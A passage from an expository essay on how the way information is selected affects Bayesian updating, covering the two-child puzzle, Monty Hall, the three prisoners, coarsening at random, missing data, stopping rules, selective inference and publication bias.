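If you are going to learn the sex of the older child and then that of the younger, the tree has seven points: one at the start, two after you learn about the older child, and four at the end. Probability theory recognises 16 events for the four possible families, including "at least one boy", but you never reach a point in the tree where that is all you know. With ten yes-or-no questions instead of two, the tree has 2,047 points, while the number of events has 309 digits. Shafer concludes that it is an illusion to think we have a method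 for updating on every event.

Shafer had been slightly more lenient in 1992. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, he wrote that without a protocol, a policy of conditioning on whatever comes along invites paradox, and perhaps manipulation by the people who supply the information. He illustrated this with the puzzle of the three prisoners, in which a guard names one who will go free. He still thought that a Bayesian argument could be persuasive if the choice of information was not systematically biased. But the only obvious way he could find to make that condition precise was to describe a chance mechanism for choosing the information, which would amount to a protocol.

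### Was the report part of the evidence all along?

Many Bayesians would reply that this is already known and that the losing gambler misapplied a sound rule. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that you must use all your relevant evidence, a requirement known as the *principle of total evidence*. Knowing E therefore entitles you to believe H to the degree P(H | E) only if you know nothing else relevant. Someone who hears that Smith has a boy also learns that a particular person chose to mention it in a particular situation. If you condition on all of that, Bayes' rule gives the correct answer, whether that is 1/3, 1/2 or 1.

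Hutchison designed the coin example partly to block this reply. The observer knows the scrutineer's rule before the draw, so it cannot be part of the *new* evidence. When a head appears, Hutchison argues, the only relevant thing the observer learns is that the coin has at least one head. The textbook rule, applied as written, then gives 1/3 whatever the scrutineer's rule is.

This isn't convincing, because the observer knew the rule but not which face it would produce. The observer therefore also learns that the scrutineer showed a head. That is a stronger statement than "the coin has a head", which would also be true if the scrutineer had shown the tail of a mixed coin. Once the model includes the visible face as well as the coin, ordinary conditioning gives every figure in the table.

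Hutchison makes a better point about persistence. The textbook formula is meant for someone who has learned the fact and nothing else relevant, but that person has no reason to trust the answer of 1/3. To be confident of it, you must also know something about how you learned the fact, for example that the procedure was persistent. He infers that the principle of total evidence is false as textbooks use it, since knowing more than the fact can make the formula safe. A defender could accept this and say that the total evidence should always have included the report.

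Someone might extend the reply by objecting that you can never learn a fact alone, because seeing a coin also teaches you that your eyes are open. Hutchison admits that he has no general test of which details are relevant. But if this objection protected the rule from every counterexample, it would also make the rule unusable, because no sentence could contain all the evidence.

The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach made this mistake too when they argued that, apart from extreme cases, any evidence that follows logically from a hypothesis must confirm it. In Hutchison's counterexample, you arrive at your office during a flu epidemic, 20% confident that both secretaries are away, and find a note saying that one of them is. If both are away, then at least one is, so that fact alone supports the hypothesis that both are. But the other secretary most likely wrote the note. Finding it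 does not follow from the hypothesis, and makes the hypothesis much less probable.

The two sides agree on all the probabilities. Hutchison expects few readers to dispute his formula, and some to say it is what they meant all along. He complains that textbooks use the letter E sometimes for a fact and sometimes for the discovery of it, and that people get wrong answers by switching between the two.

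The orthodox reply is to condition on having learned the fact. Shafer thinks Bayesians who say this have accepted that they need a protocol, because their model must already cover what they could have learned instead. He considers it deceptive to leave this requirement unstated. For evidence that nobody anticipated, he would use other methods.

### Yablo's backstories

The philosopher Stephen Yablo has proposed a way of updating that does not start from a full description of how the information arrived. His main example, in *Fine-Grained Evidence* (2026), is close to the two-child puzzle. Al and Betty each toss a coin, and you learn that at least one landed heads. This could be true because Al's did or because Betty's did, and Yablo calls these facts its *truthmakers*. The *backstory*, which is how the information reached you, can make you more confident of some truthmakers, or combinations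 of them, than of others.

In one backstory, a curtain hides both coins before they land. By prior arrangement, a sign comes out if at least one coin is heads. You see the sign but neither coin, so the probability that both are heads is 1/3. In Hutchison's terms, this report is persistent.

In another case, the curtain hides only the right-hand coin, and you see the left-hand one land heads. You cannot tell whose coin it is. The hidden coin is still as likely to be heads as tails, so the probability that both are heads is 1/2.

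Yablo explains the difference by looking at the probability of each truthmaker. Once you are certain that at least one coin landed heads, the probabilities must satisfy

P(Al's is heads) + P(Betty's is heads) − P(both are heads) = 1

Conditioning on the bare fact raises each coin's probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3 and the probability that both are heads from 1/4 to 1/3, so it multiplies all three probabilities by 4/3.

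Seeing the left-hand coin changes them by different factors. The coin you saw is Al's with probability 1/2, in which case his coin is certainly heads. Otherwise his is the hidden coin, which has an even chance of being heads. The probability that Al's coin is heads is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and by the same reasoning Betty's is also 3/4. Since at least one coin is heads, the probability that both are is 3/4 + 3/4 − 1 = 1/2.

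This helps explain why so many people answer 1/2 to Gardner's puzzle. They think of the boy as one particular child and ask about the other. Scientific American words the question as the probability that "the other child" is a boy. But "the other child" makes sense only if something has already singled out one of them, as happens when you meet Smith in the street with his son.

An orthodox Bayesian can get the same answers by adding the backstory to the evidence, and Yablo accepts that there is "nothing definitively wrong" with doing so. He objects that a sufficiently detailed description of the circumstances would often be bafflingly complex, and that nobody has probabilities ready for what would follow from it. You can always invent a suitable description once you know what answer you want, but this doesn't help someone trying to work out what to believe.

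He draws a comparison with an older example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and ends up 70% sure that it is green, 25% that it is blue and 5% that it is violet. Jeffrey doubted that any sentence could capture the exact look of the cloth, so the observer has nothing to condition on with certainty. Jeffrey instead started from the new probabilities of the colours and used them to revise the observer's other probabilities.

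Yablo does something similar with what the observation may have shown you. His rule, *active conditioning*, takes each possibility for what you saw, finds how probable the hypothesis would have been given that you saw it, and averages the results:

new P(H) = sum over t of [new P(you were shown t) × old P(H | you were shown t)]

For the visible coin, t is either Al's heads or Betty's heads. Each has a probability of 1/2, and given either one, the probability that both coins are heads is 1/2, so the average is also 1/2. This method departs from orthodoxy mainly in the weights, which you judge after the observation and which do not have to follow from your earlier probabilities.

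Yablo also lets the wording of a report affect its weight as evidence. Suppose a doctor says that your ankle is "sprained, or sprained and broken". This is logically equivalent to "sprained", so if sprains and breaks are independent, conditioning on its content leaves the probability of a break at 1/2. But the doctor has raised the possibility of a break, and if you think it equally likely that the examination revealed a sprain alone or both injuries, Yablo's rule raises the probability to 3/4. An orthodox Bayesian can agree by treating the doctor's remark as the evidence, and also gets 3/4 if doctors are three times as likely to use the longer phrase when there is a break than when there isn't.

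Making the judgments afterwards is risky, as another of Yablo's coin cases shows. You look twice, see a head each time, and think it equally likely that you saw one coin twice or two different coins. If you saw two coins, both are heads, and if you saw one coin twice, the other has an even chance of being heads. The probability that both are heads is then 3/4.

This is right only if you still consider the two possibilities equally likely after seeing the heads. If you considered them equally likely before you looked, the heads should have changed your odds, because a single coin shows heads on both looks half the time, while two different coins do so only a quarter of the time. The odds become 2 to 1 in favour of a single coin, and the probability that both coins are heads is 2/3.

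The selection mechanism matters in Yablo's method too. The answer of 1/2 for the visible coin depends on the left-hand curtain staying open however the coins land. Suppose instead that the stagehands look at both coins and always leave a head in view if there is one. You still see a single coin showing heads and are equally unsure whose it is. But the stagehands were certain to show you Al's coin if it was the only head, and had an even chance of showing it if Betty's was heads too. Given that you saw Al's, the probability that both are heads is therefore 1/3. The same goes for Betty's, so the average is also 1/3. To use active conditioning correctly, you would have to know how the stagehands chose which coin to show.

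## When can the selection be left out of the calculation?

You rarely know enough to work out everything an informant might have told you and how probable each report was, so it helps to know when you can skip this step and condition on the fact alone.

In *Updating Probabilities*, the computer scientists Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern describe the choice as one between two lists of possibilities. The *naive space* lists only the possible states of the world, while the *sophisticated space* lists every combination of a state and a report you might receive in that state. Conditioning in the sophisticated space gives the right answer if its probabilities are right. Conditioning in the naive space means crossing out the states that the report rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

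The naive space is much easier to use. If all you want to know is which of 100 people have a disease, there are about 10^30 possible states before you add any reports. You may also be unable to list the possible reports in advance. In one of Grünwald and Halpern's examples, headquarters tells a lost soldier by radio that if she is in the Red half of the region, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in a particular part of it. She could hardly have assigned that message a probability beforehand.

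### Coarsening at random

Suppose a true report leaves open a set U of states. In the sophisticated space, the posterior of any state w in U is

P(w | report of U) = P(w) × P(report of U | w) / P(report of U)

In the naive space, the probability of w given U is P(w) / P(U). This equals the probability that accounts for selection, for every state w in U, exactly when P(report of U | w) is the same for all of those states, leaving aside any that had no chance of being true. This condition is called *coarsening at random*. A report is coarse if it leaves several states open, and the coarsening is random in the sense that the probability of the report does not depend on which of those states is true.

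The report does not have to be certain in those states. Hutchison's scrutineer who ignored half of all draws still met the condition for heads, because in the other half the scrutineer showed a head whenever there was one.

### Three prisoners and three doors

Three prisoners, a, b and c, know that two of them will die and that each has a 1/3 chance of living. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. He argues that at least one of them will certainly die, so he can learn nothing about his own chances from the name. The jailer names b. Naive conditioning eliminates the state in which b lives and raises a's chance of living from 1/3 to 1/2. It would have done the same if the jailer had named c, so a could have reached 1/2 without asking.

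The sophisticated space has four combinations. If b lives, the jailer has to name c, and if c lives, he has to name b. If a lives, he can name either. Let q be the probability that he names b in that case. Then

P(a lives | jailer names b) = (1/3 × q) / (1/3 × q + 1/3) = q / (1 + q)

If the jailer tosses a coin, q is 1/2 and a's chance of survival stays at 1/3. If he names b whenever he can, q is 1, and the naive answer of 1/2 is correct when he names b. But he then names c only when b is the survivor, so on hearing "c" prisoner a should conclude that he will die, while naive conditioning still gives him a chance of 1/2. No value of q makes the naive answer right for both names.

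The Monty Hall puzzle has the same structure. A car is behind one of three doors, A, B and C, and goats are behind the other two. You pick A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens B to reveal a goat and offers to let you switch to C. If the host always opens another door with a goat behind it, and tosses a coin when he has a choice, the car is behind A with probability 1/3 and behind C with probability 2/3, so you should switch. Naive conditioning instead makes A and C equally probable.

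Jaeger (2011), in *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference*, contrasts this with a host who opens a door before you tell him your choice. The host picks one of the two goat doors at random and happens to open B. You had privately chosen A, but he could have opened that door too, so the naive answer is right. The table covers some other hosts.

| How the host chooses a door | Chance of revealing a goat behind B if the car is behind A | The same if the car is behind C | Probability that the car is behind A |
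|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids your door and the car; tosses a coin if he has a choice | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Avoids your door and the car; opens B if he can | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Avoids your door and the car; opens C if he can | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Does not know where the car is; tosses a coin between B and C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Does not know your choice; tosses a coin between the two goat doors | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

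You can sometimes act well without knowing the host's rule. In each of these rows, staying with A gives you at most an even chance of winning, so switching never lowers your chance, although how much it helps depends on the host.

### Why overlapping reports cause trouble

Under coarsening at random, any given report has the same probability in every state where it would be true. In any one state, the probabilities of the reports the informant could make must add up to 1.

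Suppose you pick door A, and the host always avoids your door and the car. You can leave out the selection, whichever door he opens, only if he was equally likely to open that door wherever the car could still be. This is impossible. If the car is behind C, he has to open B, so his probability of opening B must also be 1 when the car is behind A. If the car is behind B, he has to open C, so his probability of opening C must also be 1 when the car is behind A. But he opens only one door, so the two probabilities can't both be 1.

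Jaeger gives a way to test this without numbers. If the reports possible in one state are some, but not all, of those possible in another, the condition cannot hold for every report. With only two possible reports, such as "there is a boy" and "there is a girl" in the two-child puzzle, it fails whenever you are unsure whether both are true.

Coarsening at random is guaranteed only if no two possible reports can both be true, because the state then determines the report. Overlapping reports can also satisfy the condition, as the last two rows of the table show, but only if the procedure is suitable or the numbers happen to meet it.

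The selection can be left out, for example, when someone chooses a question without regard to the answer and then reports the answer truthfully. The host who does not know where the car is does this when he tosses a coin to choose a door and opens it to show whether the car is there. Someone drawing blindly from an urn does the same, because they choose a ball before anyone knows its colour.

The host in the last row knows where the goats are, and he satisfies the condition only because his coin is fair. If he favoured one door over another, the naive answer would be wrong for at least some of the doors he might open. The ignorant host satisfies the condition however biased his coin is. For similar reasons, Jaeger argues that choosing the question independently of the answer is the most reasonable process to have in mind when assuming coarsening at random.

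You usually cannot test the assumption by collecting more reports. As *Updating Probabilities* recounts, Richard Gill, Mark van der Laan and James Robins proved in 1997 that, with finitely many states, any pattern of reports is compatible with it. Testing it requires comparing the reports with the facts. Regular viewers of a game show can do this because they eventually see where the car was, but people who hear anecdotes seldom learn what was left out.

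### Missing data

Statisticians first met this problem in incomplete records. *Inference and missing data* (Rubin, 1976) gave two conditions under which a Bayesian can ignore the process that causes data to be missing, and selection that meets them is called *ignorable*. In 1977, Philip Dawid and James Dickey studied when selectively reported results can be analyzed as if they had not been selected.

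The first condition is that the data are *missing at random*. This means that, given the values you have, the probability of the gaps in the record does not depend on the values you lack. The gaps can still depend systematically on the values you have. In an example of Jaeger's, a doctor gives every patient one test and gives a second test only to those who were positive on the first. The first result is on record and fully determines whether the second is missing, so the doctor can ignore the selection when updating on all the recorded results.

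The second results still come only from patients who were positive on the first test, and the analysis has to use this fact because they are not a random sample of all patients. If the clinic instead threw away negative second results, whether a result was missing would depend on its value, and the first condition would fail.

The second condition is that your prior beliefs about the population are independent of your prior beliefs about the process that creates the gaps. Suppose a stranger draws one ball blind from one of the two earlier urns, and always shows it to you if the urn is 50% red but only one time in five if it is 10% red. The ball's colour has no effect on whether you see it, so the first condition holds, but the chance of seeing it depends on the urn, so the second fails. The probability of being shown a red ball is 0.5 if the urn is half red and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 if it is 10%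 red, which gives a likelihood ratio of 25 to 1 instead of 5 to 1. Even a white ball favours the half-red urn, by 0.5 to 0.18.

*In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (Linero, 2021) shows that this second condition can be a strong assumption when there are many variables, though it looks harmless in most applications and analysts often assume it without comment. Selection bias arises when the characteristics that affect the outcome also affect who gets into the data. If there are hundreds of these characteristics, and your prior treats their effects on the outcome as independent of their effects on selection, you have assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the biases they cause will almost certainly cancel out and leave a total bias close to zero.

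In one of Linero's models, the prior variance of the bias shrinks in proportion to the number of characteristics measured. This is odd, because measuring more things about people should not change your opinion of how biased the sample was. Collecting data on more people may not correct the mistake if the number of characteristics grows too.

### What to model when the conditions fail

Suppose half the people in a city are women, and 10% of women and 4% of men are infected with a virus, so the true share is 7%. If women are half as likely as men to join a survey, 6% of the participants will be infected. Researchers who record each participant's sex can correct this by giving women's results more weight. But suppose men and women are equally willing to join, and infected people are half as likely to do so as others. The survey then finds about 3.6%, and reweighting by sex hardly helps, so the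 researchers need a model of how infection affects participation.

Arruda, Chervet and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference*, build such a model into a computer simulation. The simulation draws a possible infection rate from the prior, generates a population with that rate, and then removes the people and results that the real study would have missed. A neural network is trained on many of these simulations to infer the rate in the whole population from the biased sample.

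They applied this to a study of coronavirus antibodies in Munich, in which the number of missing test results grew over five rounds. On 1,000 simulated datasets, the network's estimates were more accurate than both the raw counts and the standard correction, which weights each participant by the inverse of the probability of being included. When the simulation had no missing results, the network and the weighting method did equally well, so the network's advantage over weighting came from modelling the missing results.

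On the real data, the two methods roughly agreed in the first two rounds. In the third, the estimated share of people with antibodies was 6.70% with weighting and 5.96% with the network. In the fifth, the estimates were 11.19% and 11.73%. The corrections are modest and go in opposite directions, so a rule of thumb such as "surveys like this overestimate" would not have replaced the model.

Death can also hide the outcome. In the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study, some participants died between visits, and nobody knows whether they had developed dementia by then. Arruda and colleagues simulated people moving from health to dementia or death, then deleted the cases of dementia that a death would have concealed. A network trained on these incomplete histories recovered the rates of dementia and death about as well as one that had complete histories. A network trained on complete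 histories did much worse when given incomplete ones.

All these estimates depend on the selection the researchers chose to simulate. They tested whether a separate program could distinguish the fitted model's output from what their assumptions implied, and it could not, including for the Munich data. This test helps catch a bad model, but it cannot show that the model of selection is the true one, because a different population with a different selection might have produced the same records.

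### Stopping rules

Suppose a stranger draws blind until a red ball appears, returning each ball to the urn, and shows you every ball in order. If the first red ball is the kth, the likelihood is

p(1 − p)^(k − 1)

A stranger who had planned to draw exactly k balls, and got the same colours in the same order, would give you the same likelihood as the first stranger. With a uniform prior and k = 10, the expected share of red is 1/6 in both cases. The stopping rule doesn't affect the result because it depends only on balls you can see. After nine white balls, for example, the first stranger was certain to continue, whatever was in the urn.

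Conventional significance tests work differently. They are *frequentist* methods, which judge a procedure by how often it would go wrong with repeated use. To test whether the urn is half red, a frequentist asks how often a half-red urn would produce a proportion of red balls as low as the one observed, or lower. If the plan was to draw ten balls, this happens when at most one is red, with probability 11/1024, or about 1.1%. If the plan was to stop at the first red ball, it happens when the first nine balls are white, with probability 1/512, or about 0.2%.

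Many Bayesians find it absurd that the stranger's private intentions should affect what we can infer from ten visible balls. Frequentists reply that a researcher who can stop whenever the results look good will report too many false discoveries. Each side is right about its own question, since the frequentist is assessing the stranger's method and the Bayesian is asking about this urn.

If the stranger shows you only the last ball, the Bayesian also has to take the rule into account. The last ball shows only that the urn has some red in it, just as a ball found by a thorough search would. But if the stranger adds that it was the tenth ball, you know the other nine were white, and the expected share of red is 1/6 again.

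### Choosing the question after seeing the data

An observation can also determine which urn the question is about. Imagine a warehouse of urns in which every proportion of red balls is equally common. One stranger draws a single ball from each urn in turn until a red one appears, then asks you about the urn it came from. Another picks one urn and draws from it, returning each ball, until a red one appears. Both show you the red ball and don't mention any white ones they drew.

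The expected share of red is 2/3 for the first stranger's urn, the same as after an ordinary blind draw. The first stranger is more likely to stop at an urn with a lot of red, so stopping at this one is evidence that it has a lot of red. The second stranger would have found a red ball in any urn that had one, so the expected share stays at 1/2.

Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, generalises this distinction. He calls an unknown quantity *random* if each new attempt brings a new value of it, like the first stranger's urns, and *fixed* if it stays the same while only the data change. The posterior is proportional to

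random: prior × likelihood

fixed: prior × likelihood / probability of selection

For the warehouse, the likelihood and the probability of selection are both p. They cancel in the second formula, which leaves the prior unchanged.

In Yekutieli's example, students' abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and an exam measures ability with an error that also has variance 1. A college admits everyone who scores above zero. A professor who meets an admitted student with a score of 1 should estimate the student's ability at 0.5. If every student instead resits the exam until they score above zero, and the professor sees only that last score, the estimate for a score of 1 drops to 0.10.

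Yekutieli was opposing Dawid, who argued in a 1994 paper that a Bayesian need not adjust for having chosen the question based on the data. Dawid reasoned that the posterior already takes all the data into account, so it cannot matter when you became interested in one part of them.

Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrates the argument with ten drugs. Their true effects come from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and each measurement has an error variance of 4. The best estimate of a drug's effect is a fifth of its measured effect, whether you chose the drug beforehand or because it did best. Senn picked a drug at random in 500 simulated trials and the drug with the highest measured effect in another 500. The slope relating true to measured effects was 0.19 in the first group and 0.20 in the second, close to the theoretical 0.2.

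The best of ten results is more likely to owe something to luck, which is why this seems wrong to many people, but it is also higher, so taking off a fifth removes more. The prior already accounts for how rare large effects are, so the results for the other nine drugs don't change the estimate.

The other drugs' results do matter if you are unsure how good drugs of this kind are. Senn considers a chemical family whose average effect is unknown. Suppose you expected an effect of zero, the error variance is 1/2, the best drug measures 3 and the others average 1. If the drugs' effects are independent, the estimate for the best one is 2. If all the drugs have the same true effect, the estimate falls to 1.6 with one other drug and to about 1.0 with 99 others. If their effects differ a lot but still have something in common, the estimate can rise above 2, because the others did better than expected.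 Once you have taken the other results into account, the fact that you picked the highest one does not change the estimate.

The argument depends heavily on the prior. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 effects, most of them small, and selected the 932 whose measurements stood out. With the true distribution of effects as the prior, 95% intervals contained the true value for 888 of the 932. With a flat prior, which treats every size of effect as equally probable, they contained it for only 610, even though they did so for 95% of the full 100,000. Dawid's defenders can fairly blame the flat prior, which is a poor fit when most effects are small. But analysts often use flat priors because they don't know how large effects tend to be, and selection makes this much riskier.

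Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, add that even a correct prior guarantees accuracy only on average. In their example, you report a measurement only if it is positive. If the true value is −0.5, this happens 13% of the time, and the intervals you then report are badly wrong. These overestimates balance out across all the values the prior allows, which is enough for a strict Bayesian but doesn't help someone studying that one quantity. They also point out that it can be unclear whether a quantity is fixed or random, so they recommend always dividing by the probability of selection.

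Applying this caution to the first stranger's urn would throw away real evidence, giving an expected share of 1/2 instead of 2/3. Dawid's argument seems right as long as you have all the data and a prior you believe. The second stranger's red ball needs an adjustment because you did not see the white balls that came before it. If you had seen them, you could have used the ordinary posterior, as with any other stopping rule.

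Companies that run many experiments also have to decide whether to adjust for selection. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) discuss tests of product changes at Meta, which tend to exaggerate the benefits of the changes that the company launches. They hold that a Bayesian needs no extra adjustment for selection if each test concerns a different change. They estimate the prior from past experiments and use it to pull each result towards zero. But if the company tests one change repeatedly and counts only the tests that the change passed, the analysis has to include the selection.

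All these methods require you to know how the selection worked. In *Sampling models for selective inference*, García Rasines and Young (2025) consider only cases where this is known exactly or very precisely. They note that the problem is ill-posed when the selection is completely unknown, because many different combinations of population and selection fit the data equally well.

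## What should you believe when you do not know how the instance was selected?

A stranger holds up a red ball from a large urn of red and white balls and doesn't explain how they chose it. You initially thought every share of red was equally probable, so your expected share was 1/2. Your expected share should rise to 2/3 if the stranger drew blind, but stay at 1/2 if they searched for a red ball.

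The four main responses are to assume that the draw was random, to average over the ways the stranger might have chosen, to pick the answer that does least badly in the worst case, and to decline to give a single number.

### Assuming a random draw

The simplest response is to treat the ball as a blind draw and answer 2/3. This is reasonable if you have reason to think colour played no part in the choice, for example because the stranger is colour-blind. Otherwise, you are guessing how the stranger chose the ball.

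Gong and Meng (2017) make a similar point about the three prisoners in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*. After the jailer names b, prisoner a's chance of living depends on how the jailer chooses when he could name either b or c. Many people find it natural to assume that he has no preference, which leaves a's chance at 1/3, but Gong and Meng point out that neither the story nor the jailer's answer supports this.

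They also examine two formal rules for updating when some probabilities are unknown. Dempster's rule puts prisoner a's chance of living at 1/2, which is correct only if the jailer always names b when he can. The geometric rule puts it at 0, which is correct only if the jailer never names b when he could name c. But neither rule's answer changes if the jailer names c instead. A prisoner who follows Dempster's rule therefore assumes that the jailer always names b when he can if the prisoner hears "b", and that the jailer always names c when he can if the prisoner hears "c".

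This prisoner will accept two bets that together guarantee a loss. Before the jailer speaks, he thinks he has a 2/3 chance of dying, so he pays 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if he dies. Afterwards he thinks he has a 1/2 chance of living, so he pays 45 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if he lives. He has spent $1.05 and will collect $1 whether he lives or dies, so he loses 5 cents.

Assuming that the ball was drawn at random from the urn avoids this kind of contradiction, because a white ball would have lowered the expected share of red to 1/3. But it means treating a guess about how the ball was selected as certain.

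### Averaging over the possible mechanisms

A Bayesian can treat the selection mechanism as one more unknown and give it a prior. Let r be the probability that the stranger drew blind. Otherwise, suppose the stranger searched for a ball of one colour, equally likely to be red or white, and was sure to find one. If the share of red in the urn is p, the probability that you see a red ball is

r × p + (1 − r)/2

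Under the uniform prior p averages 1/2, so the overall probability of seeing red is r/2 + (1 − r)/2, which is 1/2. Dividing by this gives the posterior density of p:

2rp + (1 − r)

This is a mixture of the density after a blind draw, 2p, and the flat density after a search, with weights r and 1 − r. Their means are 2/3 and 1/2, so the expected share of red is

r × 2/3 + (1 − r) × 1/2 = 1/2 + r/6

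If you think a blind draw and a search equally probable, the expected share is 7/12, or about 58%.

In this example, seeing a red ball does not change the probability that the stranger drew blind, because a blind draw from an unknown urn produces red half the time, and so does a search for a colour picked by a coin toss. You learn only that the stranger did not search for white.

Now suppose that the only alternative to a blind draw was a search for red, and that the two were equally probable. The probability of seeing red is then (p + 1)/2, which averages 3/4 under the uniform prior. The posterior density is 2(1 + p)/3, and its mean is

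∫ p × 2(1 + p)/3 dp = 2/3 × (1/2 + 1/3) = 5/9, with p running from 0 to 1

This time the ball is also evidence about how the stranger chose it. A search for red was certain to produce a red ball, while a blind draw had an even chance, so the likelihood ratio is 2 to 1 in favour of the search. The probability of a blind draw falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Weighting the two means by the new probabilities gives 5/9 again, since 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 5/9.

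If the stranger either drew without looking or searched for a white ball, a red ball proves that the stranger drew without looking. The table shows the expected share of red balls in each case.

| Probability of a blind draw, before you see the ball | Otherwise a search for either colour | Otherwise a search for red | Otherwise a search for white |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51.7% | 50.9% | 66.7% |
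| 50% | 58.3% | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 65.0% | 63.6% | 66.7% |

Once you have seen the ball, your beliefs about the urn and the stranger depend on each other. In the case where the answer was 5/9, suppose you later learn that 90% of the balls are red. The probability that the stranger drew blind then rises from 1/3 to 9/19, or 47%. If you learn instead that 10% are red, it falls to 1/11, or 9%.

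With a single ball, you only need to estimate, for each possible urn, the probability that you would see a red ball, averaged over everything the stranger might have been doing. Prisoner a should keep his chance at 1/3 if he is sure that the jailer tosses a coin, or if he is sure that the jailer has a favourite name and he has no idea which name the jailer favours. Averaging in this way is no longer enough when the same source gives you a second report, because you have already learned something about the source's habits from the first.

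### Why more balls may not help

Suppose the stranger returns the ball to the urn and shows you another, using the same method each time. You begin with a probability of 1/2 for blind draws and 1/4 for each kind of search. Under the uniform prior, m blind draws all come up red with probability 1/(m + 1), while a search for red always produces red. After m red balls in a row, the odds of blind draws against a search for red are therefore 2 to m + 1, and the expected share of red is

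1/2 + m / ((m + 2)(m + 3))

This is 58% after one ball and 60% after two or three, then falls to 56% after ten and 51% after a hundred. A long run of red makes you more and more confident that the stranger is searching for red, in which case the balls are almost no evidence about the urn.

A mixture of red and white would rule out both of these searches, but the stranger could still be favouring one colour. Suppose the stranger draws blind, shows you each red ball with probability a and each white one with probability b, and quietly puts the rest back. The chance that a draw produces a red ball that you see is p × a, and for a white ball it is (1 − p) × b. So, among the balls you see,

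odds of red = [p / (1 − p)] × [a / b]

Suppose a stranger shows you balls from an urn and 90% of them are red, which is odds of 9 to 1. Those odds are the product of the odds of red in the urn and the stranger's filter, which is how many times as likely the stranger is to show you a given red ball as a given white one. The urn could be 90% red with no filter, half red with a filter of 9 to 1, or 10% red with a filter of 81 to 1. Seeing more balls gives you a better estimate of the product but doesn't help you separate its two parts.

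For example, suppose you know that there is either no filter or a filter of 9 to 1, and you think these equally probable. After seeing a million balls, 90% of them red, you can be nearly certain that the urn is either 90% red or 50% red. The probability that it is 50% red is about 74%, because 5.6% of all possible urns would show you between 89% and 91% red with the filter, compared with 2% without it. Your expected share of red is about 61%, and seeing another million balls would not change that.

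Scientists face this problem when they read published research, because researchers and journals may prefer striking results. One way to look for such selection is to collect the *t-statistics* from many studies. A t-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. Without selection, each t-statistic is the true effect divided by the standard error, plus random noise from a bell curve with variance 1.

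Some kinds of selection leave a trace in the reported results. Suppose researchers run a second test only if the first is not statistically significant, and then report the larger result. The number of results then jumps at the significance threshold. Without selection, noise would have smoothed out this jump. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (Faridani, 2026) shows that this kind of selection can always be detected with enough data, but that other kinds leave no trace in the reported t-statistics.

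In one example, the true effects follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Each researcher tests an effect twice, with independent errors that follow the same curve, and reports the larger result. The true effect is then one draw from the curve, and the noise added to it is the larger of two draws. Now suppose that honest researchers test each effect once and report the result, so the noise is a single draw, but their true effects are distributed like the larger of two draws. The sum has the same distribution in both cases, so nobody could tell the two literatures apart from their results. But the average true effect is 0 in the first and 0.56 in the second.

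In another example, an editor calculates the probability that the true effect behind each result is positive, and publishes the result with that probability. The published results look exactly like those of an honest literature in which every effect is positive, though a third of them come from negative effects. The editor's rule is equivalent to imagining a true effect that could plausibly have produced the result and publishing if that effect is positive, and these imagined effects fit the results just as well as the real ones do.

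The reported results alone therefore cannot put an upper limit on how much selection has exaggerated the effects. Faridani also developed a test for the kinds of selection that do leave detectable signs in the results. Among 19,155 results from top economics journals, the test found distortions that neither chance nor rounding could explain. It found no significant distortions among 17,680 results from large medical trials. The economics finding is good evidence of selective reporting, but the medical finding is weaker evidence of honest reporting because the test cannot detect some kinds of selection.

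### What would help

To separate the urn's contents from the effect of the filter, you need information that the stranger's choices have not shaped. For example, you could ask the stranger to do the same with a control urn that you know is half red. If 90% of the balls you see from it are red, the filter favors red 9 to 1, so an unknown urn that also gives 90% is half red too. If the control urn gives 50%, there is no filter, and the unknown urn is 90% red. This works only if the stranger treats both urns alike, so it is better if they don't know which one is the control.

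A second source can also help a lot. Ten red balls from one stranger gave an expected share of 56%. Suppose instead that ten strangers each show you one red ball from the same urn, and that each independently had an even chance of drawing blind and otherwise searched for a colour picked by a coin toss. The posterior density is then proportional to (1 + 2p)^10, and the expected share of red is 87.5%, not far below the 92% you would get from ten blind draws. The share is higher than with one stranger because ten strangers are unlikely all to have searched for red by coincidence, while one stranger searching for red could easily explain all ten balls. If the ten strangers all had the same instructions from the same employer, though, they would count as one source, and the expected share would be 56% again.

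You can also ask about the procedure. Suppose you learn that the stranger drew 1,000 balls and showed you 500 red ones and 56 white ones. The other 444 could have been any colour, so between 50% and 94% of the draws were red. The range is wide, but it no longer depends on a guess about the filter. Faridani notes that similar limits are possible for research if you know what fraction of results reached publication. With a single ball, it may be enough to ask an honest stranger whether they would have shown you a white one.

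### Guarding against the worst case

Sometimes you can't get any of this information and have no idea what prior to give the possible mechanisms. *Robust Probability Updating* (Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2016) proposes treating the problem as a game between a quizmaster and a contestant. The quizmaster sees the outcome of a random event and chooses a true message about it. The contestant hears the message, assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and receives a penalty that is larger the less probability they gave to the true outcome. The quizmaster tries to maximize the average penalty, and the contestant tries to minimize it.

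In their main example, someone rolls a fair die and tells you that the result is "1 to 4". The only other possible message was "3 to 6". Naive conditioning gives each of the four remaining numbers a probability of 1/4. But a 1 or a 2 always leads to the message "1 to 4", while a 3 or a 4 could have led to either message. The answer that does best in the worst case is 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4. If the message is "3 to 6", it is 1/6 each for 3 and 4, and 1/3 each for 5 and 6.

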